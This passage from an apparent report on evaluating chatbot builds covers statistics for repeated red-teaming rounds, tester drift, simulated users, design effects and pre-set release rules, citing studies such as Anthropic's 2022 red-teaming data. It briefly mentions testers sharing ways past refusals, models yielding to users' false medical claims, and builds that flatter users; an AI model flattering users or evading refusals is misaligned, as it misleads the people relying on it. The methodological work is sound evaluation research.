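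Some testers won't come back for another round. If the developer expects one in five to decline, it should invite 25 to fill 20 places. It should also record who declined, since dropout can change the results.

The extra recruits increase the risk of a leak. If each person independently had a 0.5% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% with 60 people, 45% with 120, and 59% with 180. The real probabilities are unknown, and someone who tests four builds could leak more than someone who tests one. Still, a developer with an unusually secret product could reasonably choose a smaller group and accept weaker evidence.

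The schedule works best for testers who are fairly easy to replace. If a developer can find only 12 suitable virologists, it could use eight in every exploratory round and keep four away from the model until the confirmatory round. Four people can't measure how often a fault occurs, but they can try approaches that the other eight never considered. Using all 12 from the start would bring more expertise to the first build but leave no fresh experts for the confirmatory round.

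### Records, secrecy and pay

To mix new and returning testers, the developer needs to know what each person has already seen. It should record which builds each person tested, when and for how long, what subjects they tried, what they were told about the builds, and what experience they have with the company's other models. The label "returning" is too crude on its own, because it covers both someone who spent twenty minutes with the first build and someone who spent thirty hours with the last two.

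It is just as important to record whether the developer used a tester's conversations in training or turned them into automatic tests. Without that record, the developer may later test the model on a familiar prompt and mistake a good answer for a general improvement.

Recruitment records won't show every recruit's earlier exposure to the model. A crowdworker may have tested an early build through another company, or an opt-in user may have seen a friend's screen. The developer can ask new recruits whether they have used an unreleased version of the model, preferably among other questions so that the desired answer isn't obvious. If someone has tested an earlier build, the developer can move them to the returning group instead of discarding their results.

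Testers shouldn't know which build they are using. Names such as "version 3" or "release candidate" reveal the order of the builds, so neutral names such as "Cedar" and "Maple" are better. When testers compare two builds, they should try them in random order. The staff who brief them and the people who later judge the conversations should use the same neutral names, since a hopeful remark from an engineer can reveal which build is newer.

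Some testers will recognise a build anyway, perhaps because it answers faster or uses fewer exclamation marks. The developer can check for this by asking testers at the end to guess which of two builds is newer. If 11 out of 20 are right, they may well have been guessing, but if 18 are, the testers can tell the builds apart, and their preferences may partly reflect what they expect from a newer model.

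The developer also shouldn't tell testers what it has fixed until they have tested the build. When a manufacturer changes a medical device because of problems in use, the FDA recommends an extra step in addition to the usual validation test: explaining the known problems to participants, showing them the old and new designs, and asking whether the new one is better. A chatbot developer could do both by letting people use the build without hints, collecting their reports, and only then describing the repair and asking for their opinion. In later rounds, the developer should count anyone who has heard the explanation as informed.

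Developers have good reasons to break this rule in exploratory rounds. Anthropic told the government testers about its safeguards and the weaknesses it already knew of, so that they could concentrate on promising areas. This saves time when the purpose is to find faults. Developers should also always warn testers in advance if the work may involve disturbing material, and they can do this without saying what they have changed.

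Fresh testers can be influenced by what other testers post in shared channels. Testers often compare discoveries in a group chat, which can help them build on each other's ideas in an exploratory round. But if someone posts a way of getting past a refusal and 40 newcomers read it, the developer learns mainly about one person's idea. The confirmatory group should therefore report privately and have no access to the earlier testers' messages. The 20 returning testers in the schedule also need a separate channel from the 40 fresh ones. Once people outside the company have access to a build, the developer can't stop them from posting about it, but it can ask the confirmatory testers afterwards what they had read.

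Pay can distort the results too. If testers earn $10 for each fault, some will split one problem into five reports, and someone who reports that the build works well will earn nothing. A bonus for high ratings would be even worse. A flat fee for a completed session avoids both problems, as long as the developer defines completion by time or effort and doesn't reject a session because the tester found no faults.

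Bug bounties pay for results, and they suit an open-ended search because the developer only wants to know that a weakness exists. The number of successful claims is a poor measure of how often customers will encounter problems, because it depends on the size of the reward, how many people tried, and what else they could have done with their time.

Testers have a reason to exaggerate if the developer keeps rehiring whoever found the most faults, and a reason to be lenient if it quietly drops the harshest critics. Ahmad and colleagues value outside experts partly because they reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest, but testers become less independent when they depend on the same company for work every month. Choosing testers at random removes much of this pressure. The fee should also stay the same from round to round, because METR's work with experienced programmers suggests that a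 large pay cut can change who agrees to take part.

### Simulated users

A developer could avoid many of these problems by having a language model play the user. The model can start each conversation with no memory of earlier builds, it won't talk to other testers, and it can repeat the same task a thousand times. OpenAI used simulated users to test GPT-6 Astra on mental health and emotional reliance, which suggests that the method is practical for long conversations but isn't evidence that simulated users behave like real people.

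A simulated user starts each round with no memory of earlier ones, but the developer may have used the same instructions and the same simulating model every time. If the developer keeps changing the chatbot until it does well with these users, the result can be a fix that works only for them, as can happen with returning human testers. Writing new characters for each round helps a little, although they may all share the simulating model's way of talking. Replacing the simulating model adds new habits but makes the rounds harder to compare, unless the developer also runs the new simulating model against an old build.

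Simulated users can also respond to hints, as Feffer and colleagues found with simulated attackers. A developer may therefore get different results by telling the simulator to look for flattery than by telling it to plan a birthday party. Developers need to hide their expectations from simulated users just as much as from human testers.

Real users also have something at stake. Someone who needs to know whether two medicines are safe together may be frightened, leave out an important detail, or stop reading after the first reassuring sentence. A language model can imitate any of this if its instructions mention it, but it doesn't need the medicine, so it seems more likely to miss harms that depend on what people feel or do after the conversation than to miss simple failures to follow a request.

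The best way to check a simulator is to test the same builds with simulated users and fresh people, giving both groups the same tasks. Their fault rates can differ, as long as they change similarly from build to build. Suppose fresh people meet a certain fault in 20%, 12% and 10% of conversations on three successive builds, while simulated users meet it in 10%, 6% and 5%. The simulated rate is half the real one each time, but it tracks the improvement well. If the simulated rate on the third build were 1% instead, the fault would seem nearly fixed even though real people still met it in 10% of conversations.

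Such a check needs enough conversations to estimate the rates, and it applies only to the faults and tasks that the developer compared. A simulator that predicts complaints about travel plans may be useless for conversations about grief. The simulator can also stop matching people after a developer has spent several builds improving the simulator's score, so the developer needs to check it against new people each time the results will influence an important decision.

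Simulated users can therefore take over some of the repetitive work in exploratory rounds, such as checking that an old fault hasn't returned. Ahmad and colleagues see automated red teaming as a way to save people's time for the most valuable work. In the schedule above, a developer might use simulated users between rounds and perhaps cut an exploratory round from 40 places to 30. The 40 fresh people in the confirmatory round are much harder to replace, because they can reveal that the simulator was wrong.

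## Telling a change in the model from a change in the testers

Suppose a group of testers finds bad replies in 12% of their conversations with one build. Two rounds later, the same testers find them in 6% of their conversations with a newer build. Part of the fall may come from tester drift or fitted fixes, so the developer may have reduced the problem by less than half.

The two percentages aren't enough to tell whether the model or the testers changed. The developer also needs to know what the returning testers would report about the old build now, and what new testers would report about both builds.

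### Two builds and two groups

To find out, the developer keeps the old build running, with the instructions and safeguards it had at the time. It then gives each returning and fresh tester either the old or the new build at random. Everyone tests during the same week, so if a rival releases an impressive chatbot and people become harder to please, this affects all four groups. The share of conversations with bad replies might look like either of these cases:

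| Testers | Case 1, old build | Case 1, new build | Case 2, old build | Case 2, new build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 12% | 9% | 12% | 9% |
| Returning | 9% | 6% | 12% | 6% |

In case 1, the returning testers' rate is 3 points below the fresh testers' on both builds, so something about them has changed that has nothing to do with the new build. Both groups also report 3 points less on the new build than on the old one. The original fall therefore splits into two parts:

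12 − 6 = (12 − 9) + (9 − 6)

The first bracket is tester drift, the change in what the returning testers report about the old build. The second is the improvement in the model, the difference between the builds when returning testers use both now. The developer has removed a quarter of the problem rather than half.

In case 2, the returning testers find as many bad replies in the old build as fresh testers do, so they don't seem to have become more lenient or more cautious in general. But they find a 6-point improvement in the new build, while fresh testers find only 3. This suggests the fix is fitted to the returning testers. Perhaps the developer taught the model to handle the role-play they like, and customers who ask in other ways get half the benefit.

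The number that separates the cases is

extra gain = (returning testers' fall) − (fresh testers' fall)

which is 0 in case 1 and 3 points in case 2. Economists call this a difference in differences.

Case 2 has other possible explanations besides a fitted fix. The returning testers may have recognised the new build and judged it kindly. Or they may have grown more lenient in general but also remembered where the old build's faults were, so that the two changes cancelled out on that build alone. To check, the developer can have independent judges review all the conversations without knowing who the testers were or which build they had. If the judges find that the new build gave the returning testers as many bad replies as it gave the fresh testers, the returning testers were underreporting. If the judges find fewer in the returning testers' conversations, the developer can run both groups'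 opening requests through both builds, as Jahani and colleagues did with their image generators. A fitted fix should make the new build do particularly well on the returning testers' requests.

Drift can also hide an improvement. If practice had made the returning testers better at provoking faults, they might find bad replies in 15% of conversations with the old build and 12% with the new one. The original comparison would then show 12% in both rounds, and the developer might abandon a repair that had worked.

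The split in case 1 assumes that drift lowers each build's rate by the same number of percentage points. Drift might instead lower each rate by the same proportion. If returning testers report only three-quarters of what fresh testers do, fresh rates of 12% and 9% would become 9% and 6.75%. These rates are too close to those in case 1 to distinguish in any realistic round, but the choice matters more when the builds differ a lot. A developer should decide in advance whether to compare points or proportions.

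A developer that only wants to know how much the model has improved for new customers can test both builds using only fresh testers. Their results show a 3-point improvement in both cases. The returning testers' results help explain why the earlier comparison was wrong, and a result like case 2 would be a reason to re-examine how the developer made its repairs.

### What has to be true of the groups

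Randomly assigning testers to builds makes the comparison between builds fair. The comparison between fresh and returning testers is weaker, because chance doesn't usually decide who is in each group. The developer should recruit both groups in the same way, or recruit everyone at the start and randomly choose who waits until a later round to begin testing.

It can also compare the fresh testers' result on the old build with the returning testers' first result on that build. In each case above, both figures are 12%. A large mismatch would suggest that the groups differ, or that people's standards in general have changed since the first round.

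Selective dropout can look like drift, as it did with the 40 volunteers whose average score rose when the dissatisfied ones left. The developer should therefore compare returning testers' results with their own earlier results, not with the average for everyone who took part.

The groups also need similar tasks. A new tester with a new instruction sheet and a returning tester still following the old one are running different tests. Feffer and colleagues found that, in more than 20,000 simulated attacks on five models, the instructions affected success nearly as much as the choice of model did. Human testers may follow instructions less closely than software does, but giving everyone the same sheet takes little effort.

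### How Google measured what its users had learned

Google's search advertising group faced a similar problem with far more people. Someone who sees many poor advertisements may learn to ignore all advertisements, which the company calls ads blindness. If Google shows more advertisements, clicks may rise at first and then fall as users adapt. The group wanted to measure this adaptation separately from the immediate effect. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* that small changes in the immediate effect, due to the season or to other updates, could hide the adaptation. They found it basically impossible to correct for these changes with a statistical model, so they changed the experiment.

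One method, similar to Bing's, compares two groups on the same version after one group has used a changed version for a long period. But the result is available only at the end of that period, which may be months later.

To get results sooner, they ran a second experiment alongside the first. Each day they drew a new random set of users from a large pool that normally saw the old version, showed them the changed version for that day, and compared them with the users who had been seeing it all along. Both groups saw the same version on the same day, so the difference between them measured how much the long-exposed users had adapted. For ten changes to the number and ranking of advertisements, users' willingness to click shifted quickly at first and then levelled off.

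The experiment actually followed cookies, the small files that identify a browser. People delete cookies, so the long-exposed group might have contained an unusual kind of user. Hohnhold and colleagues thought this was unlikely to explain their results, because advertisement quality predicted how people adapted, and they saw no reason for it to predict a bias in the cookies. They also checked, among other things, whether larger changes had larger effects. Google eventually cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search by about half over two years, partly because of these studies.

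Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, argue that the method can measure user learning outside advertising. The chatbot equivalent is to compare returning testers with fresh ones on the new build. This comparison would give 9% against 6% in both cases in the table above, so it couldn't separate general drift from a fitted fix. Google didn't need to separate them, since it wasn't repairing the new version to suit the people in the experiment. A chatbot developer does, so it needs the old build as well. It also has far fewer people in its tests, so it can't expect to trace a smooth day-to-day curve.

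A developer can look for rapid changes within a round. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021) describes an experiment in which a button on msn.com that used to open Outlook.com began to open the Mail app instead. Some users kept clicking it because they expected it to work as before, and the difference in clicks between the two versions shrank rapidly over the following days as users learned what the button now did. Returning testers may also need time to unlearn habits from the old build, so the developer should compare their first few conversations with their later ones before treating the average as typical.

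### How much of the difference is chance

Suppose that each of the four groups has 400 conversations. Even if nothing has changed, two groups will rarely find exactly the same share of bad replies. For a share p in n independent conversations, the standard error, or typical size of a chance difference, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For 12% of 400 conversations the standard error is 1.6 points, and for 9% it is 1.4. To get the standard error of the difference, the developer squares both numbers, adds them and takes the square root, which gives 2.2 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a measured improvement of 3 points is compatible with anything from a model that is 1 point worse to one that is 7 points better.

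Even this is too optimistic, because one person's conversations aren't independent. A strict tester will be strict in all of them, so the twentieth adds less information than a first conversation with a new tester.

Statisticians describe this likeness with a correlation r, which is 0 if two conversations with one person are no more alike than conversations with two different people, and 1 if all of one person's conversations have the same result. With m conversations per tester, the developer divides the number of conversations by the *design effect*, the same correction that made 4,000 synthetic prompts worth only about 79:

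1 + (m − 1)r

If r is 0.1, 400 conversations are worth very different amounts depending on how many people have them:

| Testers | Conversations each | Design effect | Equivalent independent conversations | Standard error of the gap between 12% and 9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 2.9 | 138 | 3.7 points |
| 80 | 5 | 1.4 | 286 | 2.6 points |
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 400 | 2.2 points |

With 20 testers, the improvement is smaller than its standard error. Asking them to work longer doesn't help much, because at this r, 20 people can never provide more information than 200 independent conversations.

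The value of r used here is an assumption, and the developer should estimate it from its own records. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, which uses the same formula for students taught in groups, reports that most such correlations lie between 0 and 0.20. One sign of a high r is that testers' rates differ more than chance would explain. If 20 testers have 20 conversations each and the overall rate is 12%, each tester's rate would typically be about 7 points from the average by chance alone. With an r of 0.1, the typical distance would be about 12 points.

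The developer can simplify the calculation further by working out one rate per tester and treating the 20 rates as its data. If their standard deviation is 12.4 points, the standard error of their average is 12.4/√20, or 2.8 points, the same as the design effect gives for the old build. This works well when each tester has about the same number of conversations.

Either calculation requires the developer to know which tester had which conversation. *Fitness-Related Short Video Engagement and Body Appreciation*, for example, reports a survey of 536 people in 12 class sections. The researchers hadn't kept records of which section each person was in, so they couldn't estimate the correlation within sections. They could only calculate that their sample would be worth about 373 independent people if the correlation was 0.01, and about 100 if it was 0.10.

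Tasks can create the same problem as testers. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026), a study of models that yield to users' false medical claims, checked an automatic judge on 480 items, 48 from each of only 10 medical questions. The researchers allowed for this grouping when they planned the check, and they calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling whole questions instead of single items. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, from 0.44 to 1.34. On another reading test it rose by only a tenth. *evalci* (2026) provides these calculations in a standalone software library, so developers don't have to program them themselves.

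The extra gain is harder to measure than an improvement, because all four groups contribute to its error. In case 2, its standard error is 5.0 points with 20 testers per group and 3.5 points with 80, so an extra gain of 3 points could easily be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the developer would need about 3,000 independent conversations in each group. Few developers will do this, so they will usually detect only severe fitting from counts alone. For example, if the old build failed in 30% of conversations in both groups, and the new one failed in 25% for fresh testers and 5% for returning ones, the extra gain would be 20 points. With 80 testers per group, this would be about four standard errors. For finding a smaller extra gain, reading the conversations and exchanging the groups' prompts seem more promising than adding a few testers.

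If the developer assumes that drift affects both builds equally, it can average the fresh and returning testers' estimates of the improvement. In case 1, with 80 testers per group, averaging reduces the standard error from 2.6 points to 1.7. But assuming equal drift means assuming there is no fitted fix, and the data will rarely be good enough to check this.

### When other people judge the conversations

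Independent judges have habits too. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between a model whose answers matched human ratings and a slightly worse copy. One dataset contained social media comments in batches of 20, with the same raters labelling every comment in a batch. On four of the measures they tried, 500 ratings were enough to detect the difference when the simulation ignored the batches, but 2,500 were needed when it kept each batch together. They recommend having more people rate each item, which for a chatbot would mean having several judges read the same conversation.

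Replacing the judges with a language model doesn't remove the difficulty. The choice of model and the wording of its instructions affect every score, much as one strict judge would. Messing (2026) found in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that ignoring these choices made standard errors 53% to 70% too small in two applications. Collecting more conversations made the problem worse, because the calculated uncertainty shrank while the error from the judge stayed the same.

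A *mixed model* can separate the judges' or testers' general tendencies from the differences a developer wants to measure. For rounds of testing, it might be

result = average + build + experience + (build × experience) + tester's own baseline + chance

The fourth term is the extra gain. The fifth accounts for some people finding more faults than others on every build, so that a few unusual people don't distort the rest of the analysis.

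*Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such a baseline can reveal. Crowdworkers read 200 conversations about film recommendations and rated them on 18 qualities, from 1 to 5. When the analysis ignored who had given each rating, single ratings had no measurable reliability for 17 of the qualities, because the differences between strict and lenient raters hid the differences between conversations.

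Once each rater had a baseline, the reliability of a single rating ranged from 0.12 for humanness to 0.30 for accuracy and satisfaction, where 1 would mean that the rating depended only on the conversation. Averaging ratings from about five people raised reliability to between 0.41 and 0.69. The conversations were between two people, but a developer asking whether a chatbot build seems warm or human should expect similar problems with reliability.

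### A few people made most of Anthropic's attacks in 2022

The calculations so far have used the same number of conversations for every tester. When testers can choose how much to do, a few of them do most of the work. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks by 324 crowdworkers on Anthropic's early language models. About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, an average of more than 600 each.

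If r had been 0.1 and everyone had made the same number of attacks, about 120 each, the 38,961 attacks would have given as much information as about 3,000 independent ones. Some people made far more attacks than others, so m should be the average weighted by how many attacks each person made, which is about 500. With the same r, that reduces the figure to about 760. The paper doesn't report r, but some of the attacks were very alike. A few workers reused a template that asked for an insulting term for a group, starting with a given letter, and changed only the group and the letter. They were paid for each set of five conversations, so this was a quick way to earn more.

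These figures would apply to an estimate of the overall success rate. The study mainly compared models, and workers were assigned to them at random without knowing which model was which. A worker who attacks several models affects the results for all of them, so part of that worker's influence cancels out in the comparison.

Ganguli and colleagues then checked the comparison with a mixed model that gave each worker a baseline and adjusted for the harmfulness of the planned attack, the platform the worker used, and the size and type of AI model. Some workers were particularly effective, but the main results held after the adjustment, including the finding that models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they got larger. A small group of prolific workers therefore doesn't necessarily invalidate a comparison, at least when workers are assigned to models at random.

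The adjustment gave each worker one baseline for the whole project, so it couldn't show whether someone's five-hundredth attack was better than their first. Measuring the effect of practice would require adding a term to the statistical model for how many conversations the person had already had. A developer can also prevent most of the problem by limiting the number of conversations per person, which seems like a very good idea given Anthropic's old data.

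Three reviewers also re-rated a sample of the study's attacks. On a five-point scale, agreement among them and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker's own rating. Attackers apparently saw their own attacks somewhat differently from people who only read them. This is another reason to use outside judges, and more than one, when comparing returning and fresh testers.

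### Comparing builds in pairs

Returning testers have an advantage that the calculations so far have ignored. If the same person tests both builds, the developer can subtract one result from the other, and much of that person's strictness and skill disappears. For two builds A and B, Miller gives the standard error of a paired difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × correlation × SE_A × SE_B)

The more closely people's results on one build resemble their results on the other, the more precise the comparison becomes.

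If 40 returning testers have 20 conversations each, with half the testers using the old build and half the new one, the gap between 12% and 9% has a standard error of 3.7 points. If each tester instead has ten conversations with each build, in random order, the standard error can fall to about 2.1 points for the same amount of work. The lower figure assumes that each person's tendency to find faults carries over fully from one build to the other. If it carries over only half as well, the standard error is about 2.6 points, still well below 3.7.

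People also seem to be better at comparing than at giving absolute scores. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026), raters scored simulated hearing consultations by an AI system and by people. They agreed more about which consultations were better than about exact scores, so the researchers compared the AI and the human on the same case.

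Automatic tests can gain even more precision, because a program can ask each build the same question many times. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) gives a standard error of 4 points for a paired comparison and 1 to 2 points after averaging repeated answers. A developer can repeat testers' opening requests in the same way, but after several turns the conversations will differ, because the two builds will have given different replies and the tester will have responded to them differently.

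Pairing is awkward with fresh testers because they are no longer fresh when they reach the second build. Trying the first build may also change how they see the second, as the repeated tasks in Chandler and colleagues' experiment suggest. One solution is to let fresh testers try both builds in random order, but rely on the first half of each session for evidence about new customers. The second half can still show which build they prefer.

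A developer can test the whole procedure by secretly giving testers the same build twice under two names, such as "Maple" and "Cedar". If testers consistently prefer Maple, the preference must come from the names, the order or something else in the procedure. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of check in automatic testing, where it compares two samples from the same model.

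Returning testers can give a precise estimate that is still wrong for new customers. In case 2, a paired comparison with 40 of them would have a standard error of only 1.9 points, but it would be centred on an improvement of 6 points when new customers get 3. Together, the two errors give a typical miss of √(3² + 1.9²), or about 3.6 points. Forty fresh testers who each used one build would be right on average but have a standard error of 3.7 points, so for a small round the two methods are about equally accurate. With 160 people in each group, the typical miss would fall to 1.8 points for the fresh testers but only to 3.1 for the returning ones, because a larger sample reduces the chance error but not the 3-point error that comes from fitting the fix to the returning testers.

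## Setting the rule for release

However carefully developers measure a build, they still need a rule for deciding whether the results are good enough to release it. The rule has to allow for error, because a build that should fail will sometimes pass a round of testing.

### How much a pass is worth

The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose that one in five of a company's finished builds is unacceptable. A round of testing catches 80% of those, so its miss rate is 20%, and it passes 90% of the acceptable ones. If 1,000 builds go through testing, these remain:

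| Stage | Unacceptable builds | Acceptable builds | Chance that a remaining build is unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| After one pass | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |
| After a second pass, independent testers | 8 | 648 | 1.2% |
| After a second pass, same blind spots and verdicts | 40 | 720 | 5.3% |

A second group of testers that is no better than the first, but makes its mistakes independently, catches 32 of the 40 bad builds that passed the first round. If the second group has the same blind spots as the first and reaches the same verdicts, all 760 builds pass again and the developer learns nothing. Most real rounds will fall between these two cases. If the second round copies the first verdict half the time and is independent the other half, the chance that a build that passed is bad falls from 5.3% after the first round to 3.4% after the second.

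The same calculation is shorter with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (miss rate / share of acceptable builds passed)

The odds that a build is bad start at 1 to 4, or 0.25, and each independent pass multiplies them by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. For a second round, the relevant miss rate is the one for bad builds that passed the first. If the first group held only short chats, the bad builds it passed will tend to be those that fail in long conversations. Another group that holds only short chats will miss most of those too, even if it has never seen the model before.

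More rounds therefore help only to the extent that they can find different problems. Returning testers can miss the same things again, but sixty new crowdworkers with the same instructions and one-hour limit may also miss most of what the last sixty missed. A month-long trial with a few users, or a review by pharmacists, could easily add more. OpenAI has reached a similar view of its own safety testing. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ*, the company thinks fixed tests, observation of models in real use, and attacks by AI agents give stronger evidence together than any of them does alone.

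Results from earlier builds count for less because the developer has since changed the model. They are most useful for setting the starting chance that a build is unacceptable. If testers were still finding serious new faults in the last exploratory round, one in five is probably too low. A starting chance of one in two falls to 18% after one pass and 4.7% after two independent passes.

A developer will rarely know its miss rate. It could estimate the rate by giving testers builds it has already rejected, under neutral names, though this is expensive. If testers caught 8 out of 10 such builds, the 95% confidence interval for the share they catch would still run from about 44% to 97%.

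### Why the rule comes before the last round

Suppose a company has loosely agreed that a build may invent sources in no more than 10% of conversations. The confirmatory round finds invented sources in 8% of 400 conversations. One manager thinks the build has passed, because 8% is below the limit. Another points out that the confidence interval reaches 10.7%, so the company hasn't shown that the true rate is below 10%. Both readings are reasonable, and with the launch a week away, the company will probably choose the first.

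Having several measures to choose from makes this worse. If an unacceptable build has a 20% chance of passing on each of three unrelated measures, and the company decides after testing which one matters, the build has a 49% chance of passing on at least one.

A rule written before the round can settle these questions while nobody knows whom the answers will favour. It should name the build, the testers, the number of conversations and the judges. It should set a limit for each kind of fault and specify whether the estimate or the top of the confidence interval has to be below it. It should also set a limit on refusals of harmless requests and state what happens if the build fails. Similarly, in medical research, Penn State's *Treatment Effects Monitoring; Safety Monitoring* explains that the statistical methods for checking a trial while it is running all require the investigators to state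 their objectives clearly in advance.

AI companies' own frameworks set part of the rule in advance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* commits the company to automatic evaluations with preset performance levels that indicate when a model may have become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. Red teaming by human experts provides additional evidence for checking those results, and the final determination is a "holistic judgment". The framework doesn't specify a number of testers or rounds, or a maximum failure rate for human testing.

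Two of OpenAI's other commitments would also suit a rule for human testing. The company has sometimes treated a model as dangerous without direct evidence because it couldn't rule the danger out. By that standard, the build with 8% invented sources would fail. OpenAI also writes down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and which foreseeable changes might make that reasoning invalid. For example, a chatbot's pass might lapse if its developer later let it remember earlier conversations.

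Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold, so it asks for a strong argument that the model is safe. One of the policy's goals is closer to a measurable standard for red teaming. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to improve its internal red teaming until it finds potential jailbreaks better than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. This comparison could reveal the internal team's blind spots, as long as the outside participants keep looking in new places.

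Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets out when a changed model needs a full new assessment. After each post-training run, the company checks whether the new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. If it does, and this could undermine the case for accepting the risk, the company assesses the model again. It may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible body accepts the remaining risk.

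These frameworks mainly concern catastrophes. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A build can flatter users much more without gaining new capabilities, so a rule like Google DeepMind's wouldn't necessarily trigger a new assessment. Developers need separate written criteria for ordinary behaviour.

A company can also rewrite its rules. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level. In February 2026 it substantially changed the policy, which now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was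 also revising its main safety framework. A company should be able to improve its rules, but it should date each change, give its reasons, and apply the new version only to rounds that haven't started.

### Testing until something passes

Suppose that a build fails its confirmatory round. The developer rewrites a sentence in its instructions, calls it a new build and tests it again. If the build was unacceptable and the change was superficial, it still has a 20% chance of passing each independent round. The chance that it passes at least one of four is

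1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59

or 59%. With the same invented numbers as before, a company that allowed every build up to four attempts would release about 118 of the 200 unacceptable builds and practically all of the acceptable ones. About 13% of its releases would be unacceptable, compared with 5.3% if each build had only one attempt.

The company can see the danger much more clearly by looking at a build's whole record. Of the original 1,000 builds, about 20 unacceptable ones would fail three rounds and then pass the fourth, compared with fewer than one acceptable build. A build with that record therefore has about a 97% chance of being unacceptable, even though the company could truthfully write in its memo for the launch meeting that the build passed its latest round.

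A build that has actually been repaired is worth testing again. In the example, 240 builds fail their first round, and 160 of these are unacceptable. If repairs fix half of the unacceptable builds and do no damage elsewhere, 80 unacceptable and 160 acceptable builds go into the next round, where 16 of the unacceptable builds and 144 of the acceptable ones pass. A repaired build that passes then has a 10% chance of being unacceptable, almost twice the chance for a build that passed the first time. If it also passes a second independent round, the chance falls to 2.4%.

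It therefore seems sensible to require two passes after a failure, from testers who had no part in the failed round. If the same testers return and the repair is a fitted fix, the build's chance of passing may be far above 20%. The failed round becomes exploratory, which is much how the FDA treats a validation test that reveals design flaws. The company should keep that round's results in the record and describe what it changed, so that whoever decides on release can judge whether the repair addressed the cause.

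### Looking at the results early

A different problem arises when a company keeps checking the results of a single round as they arrive. Suppose it plans to compare a new build with the old one using 500 conversations with each. It will call the difference real if the *p-value* is below 5%. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the builds were equally good. The company checks after every 100 conversations and stops as soon as the p-value falls below 5%.

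Each extra check of the results makes it more likely that a chance difference will be mistaken for a real one. *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, cites calculations that Armitage and others published in 1969. With five equally spaced checks, the probability of declaring a difference where none exists rises from 5% to 14.2%. In half of those cases, the new build will seem better. Two checks give 8.3%, according to course slides from the University of Washington (2023), and a thousand give 53%.

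Five separate tests would give 22.6%. The figure for repeated looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier conversations, so the results tend to be similar. But when testing continues until a pass, each round uses new conversations, so an unlucky early result doesn't lower a later one.

The remedy is to demand stronger evidence at each look, so that the total probability of a false result stays at 5%. Statisticians call these stricter thresholds sequential limits. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives several sets for five looks, including these two, named after their inventors:

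| Look | Pocock: stop if p is below | O'Brien-Fleming: stop if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0158 | 0.000005 |
| 2 | 0.0158 | 0.0013 |
| 3 | 0.0158 | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 0.0158 | 0.0228 |
| 5 | 0.0158 | 0.0417 |

Pocock's limits make it easier to stop early, but their strict final limit means the round may need more conversations to detect the same improvement. The O'Brien-Fleming limits make an early success almost impossible and leave the last look close to an ordinary test. They probably suit a release decision better, because few developers would want to release a build after a fifth of the conversations, and the main reason to look that early is to check for something badly wrong.

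A company should normally decide before the round how many times it will look at the results, and when. The statistician Klim McPherson gave this advice for medical trials in 1974, according to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. Later methods, known as alpha spending, recalculate the limits if a look happens earlier or later than planned. They work only if the results did not influence the timing, so the company may move a look because half the testers were on holiday, but may not add one because the first conversations went well.

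These limits also assume that each new batch is independent of the previous one. This fails if the same twenty people supply every batch, because the fifth batch reflects the same habits as the first. The simplest solution is to add new testers between looks at the data and to analyse one result per tester.

The release rule should not delay a response to a serious fault. If, on the first morning, a tester gets the model to give instructions for making a nerve agent, the company can stop the round immediately. Sequential limits mainly protect against approving a build too soon. If the company also stopped for every unlucky run of ordinary complaints, it would reject more builds that are acceptable.

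### What no failures can prove

For the most serious faults, a company may want to see no failures at all. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) restates a simple rule for surgeons in this situation. If none of n patients has had a complication, and n is more than 30, the complication rate could still be as high as 3/n at 95% confidence.

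If 300 independent test sessions produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. This is the earlier 3/p rule for finding uncommon faults, rearranged. If the released product has a million conversations a day and customers use it as the testers did, a 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable if the failures were bad restaurant recommendations, but it would be appalling if they encouraged suicide.

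If 20 people hold 15 conversations each, the design effect weakens the evidence further. With the correlation of 0.1 used earlier, the 300 conversations provide about as much evidence as 125 independent ones, and the upper limit rises to about 2.4%.

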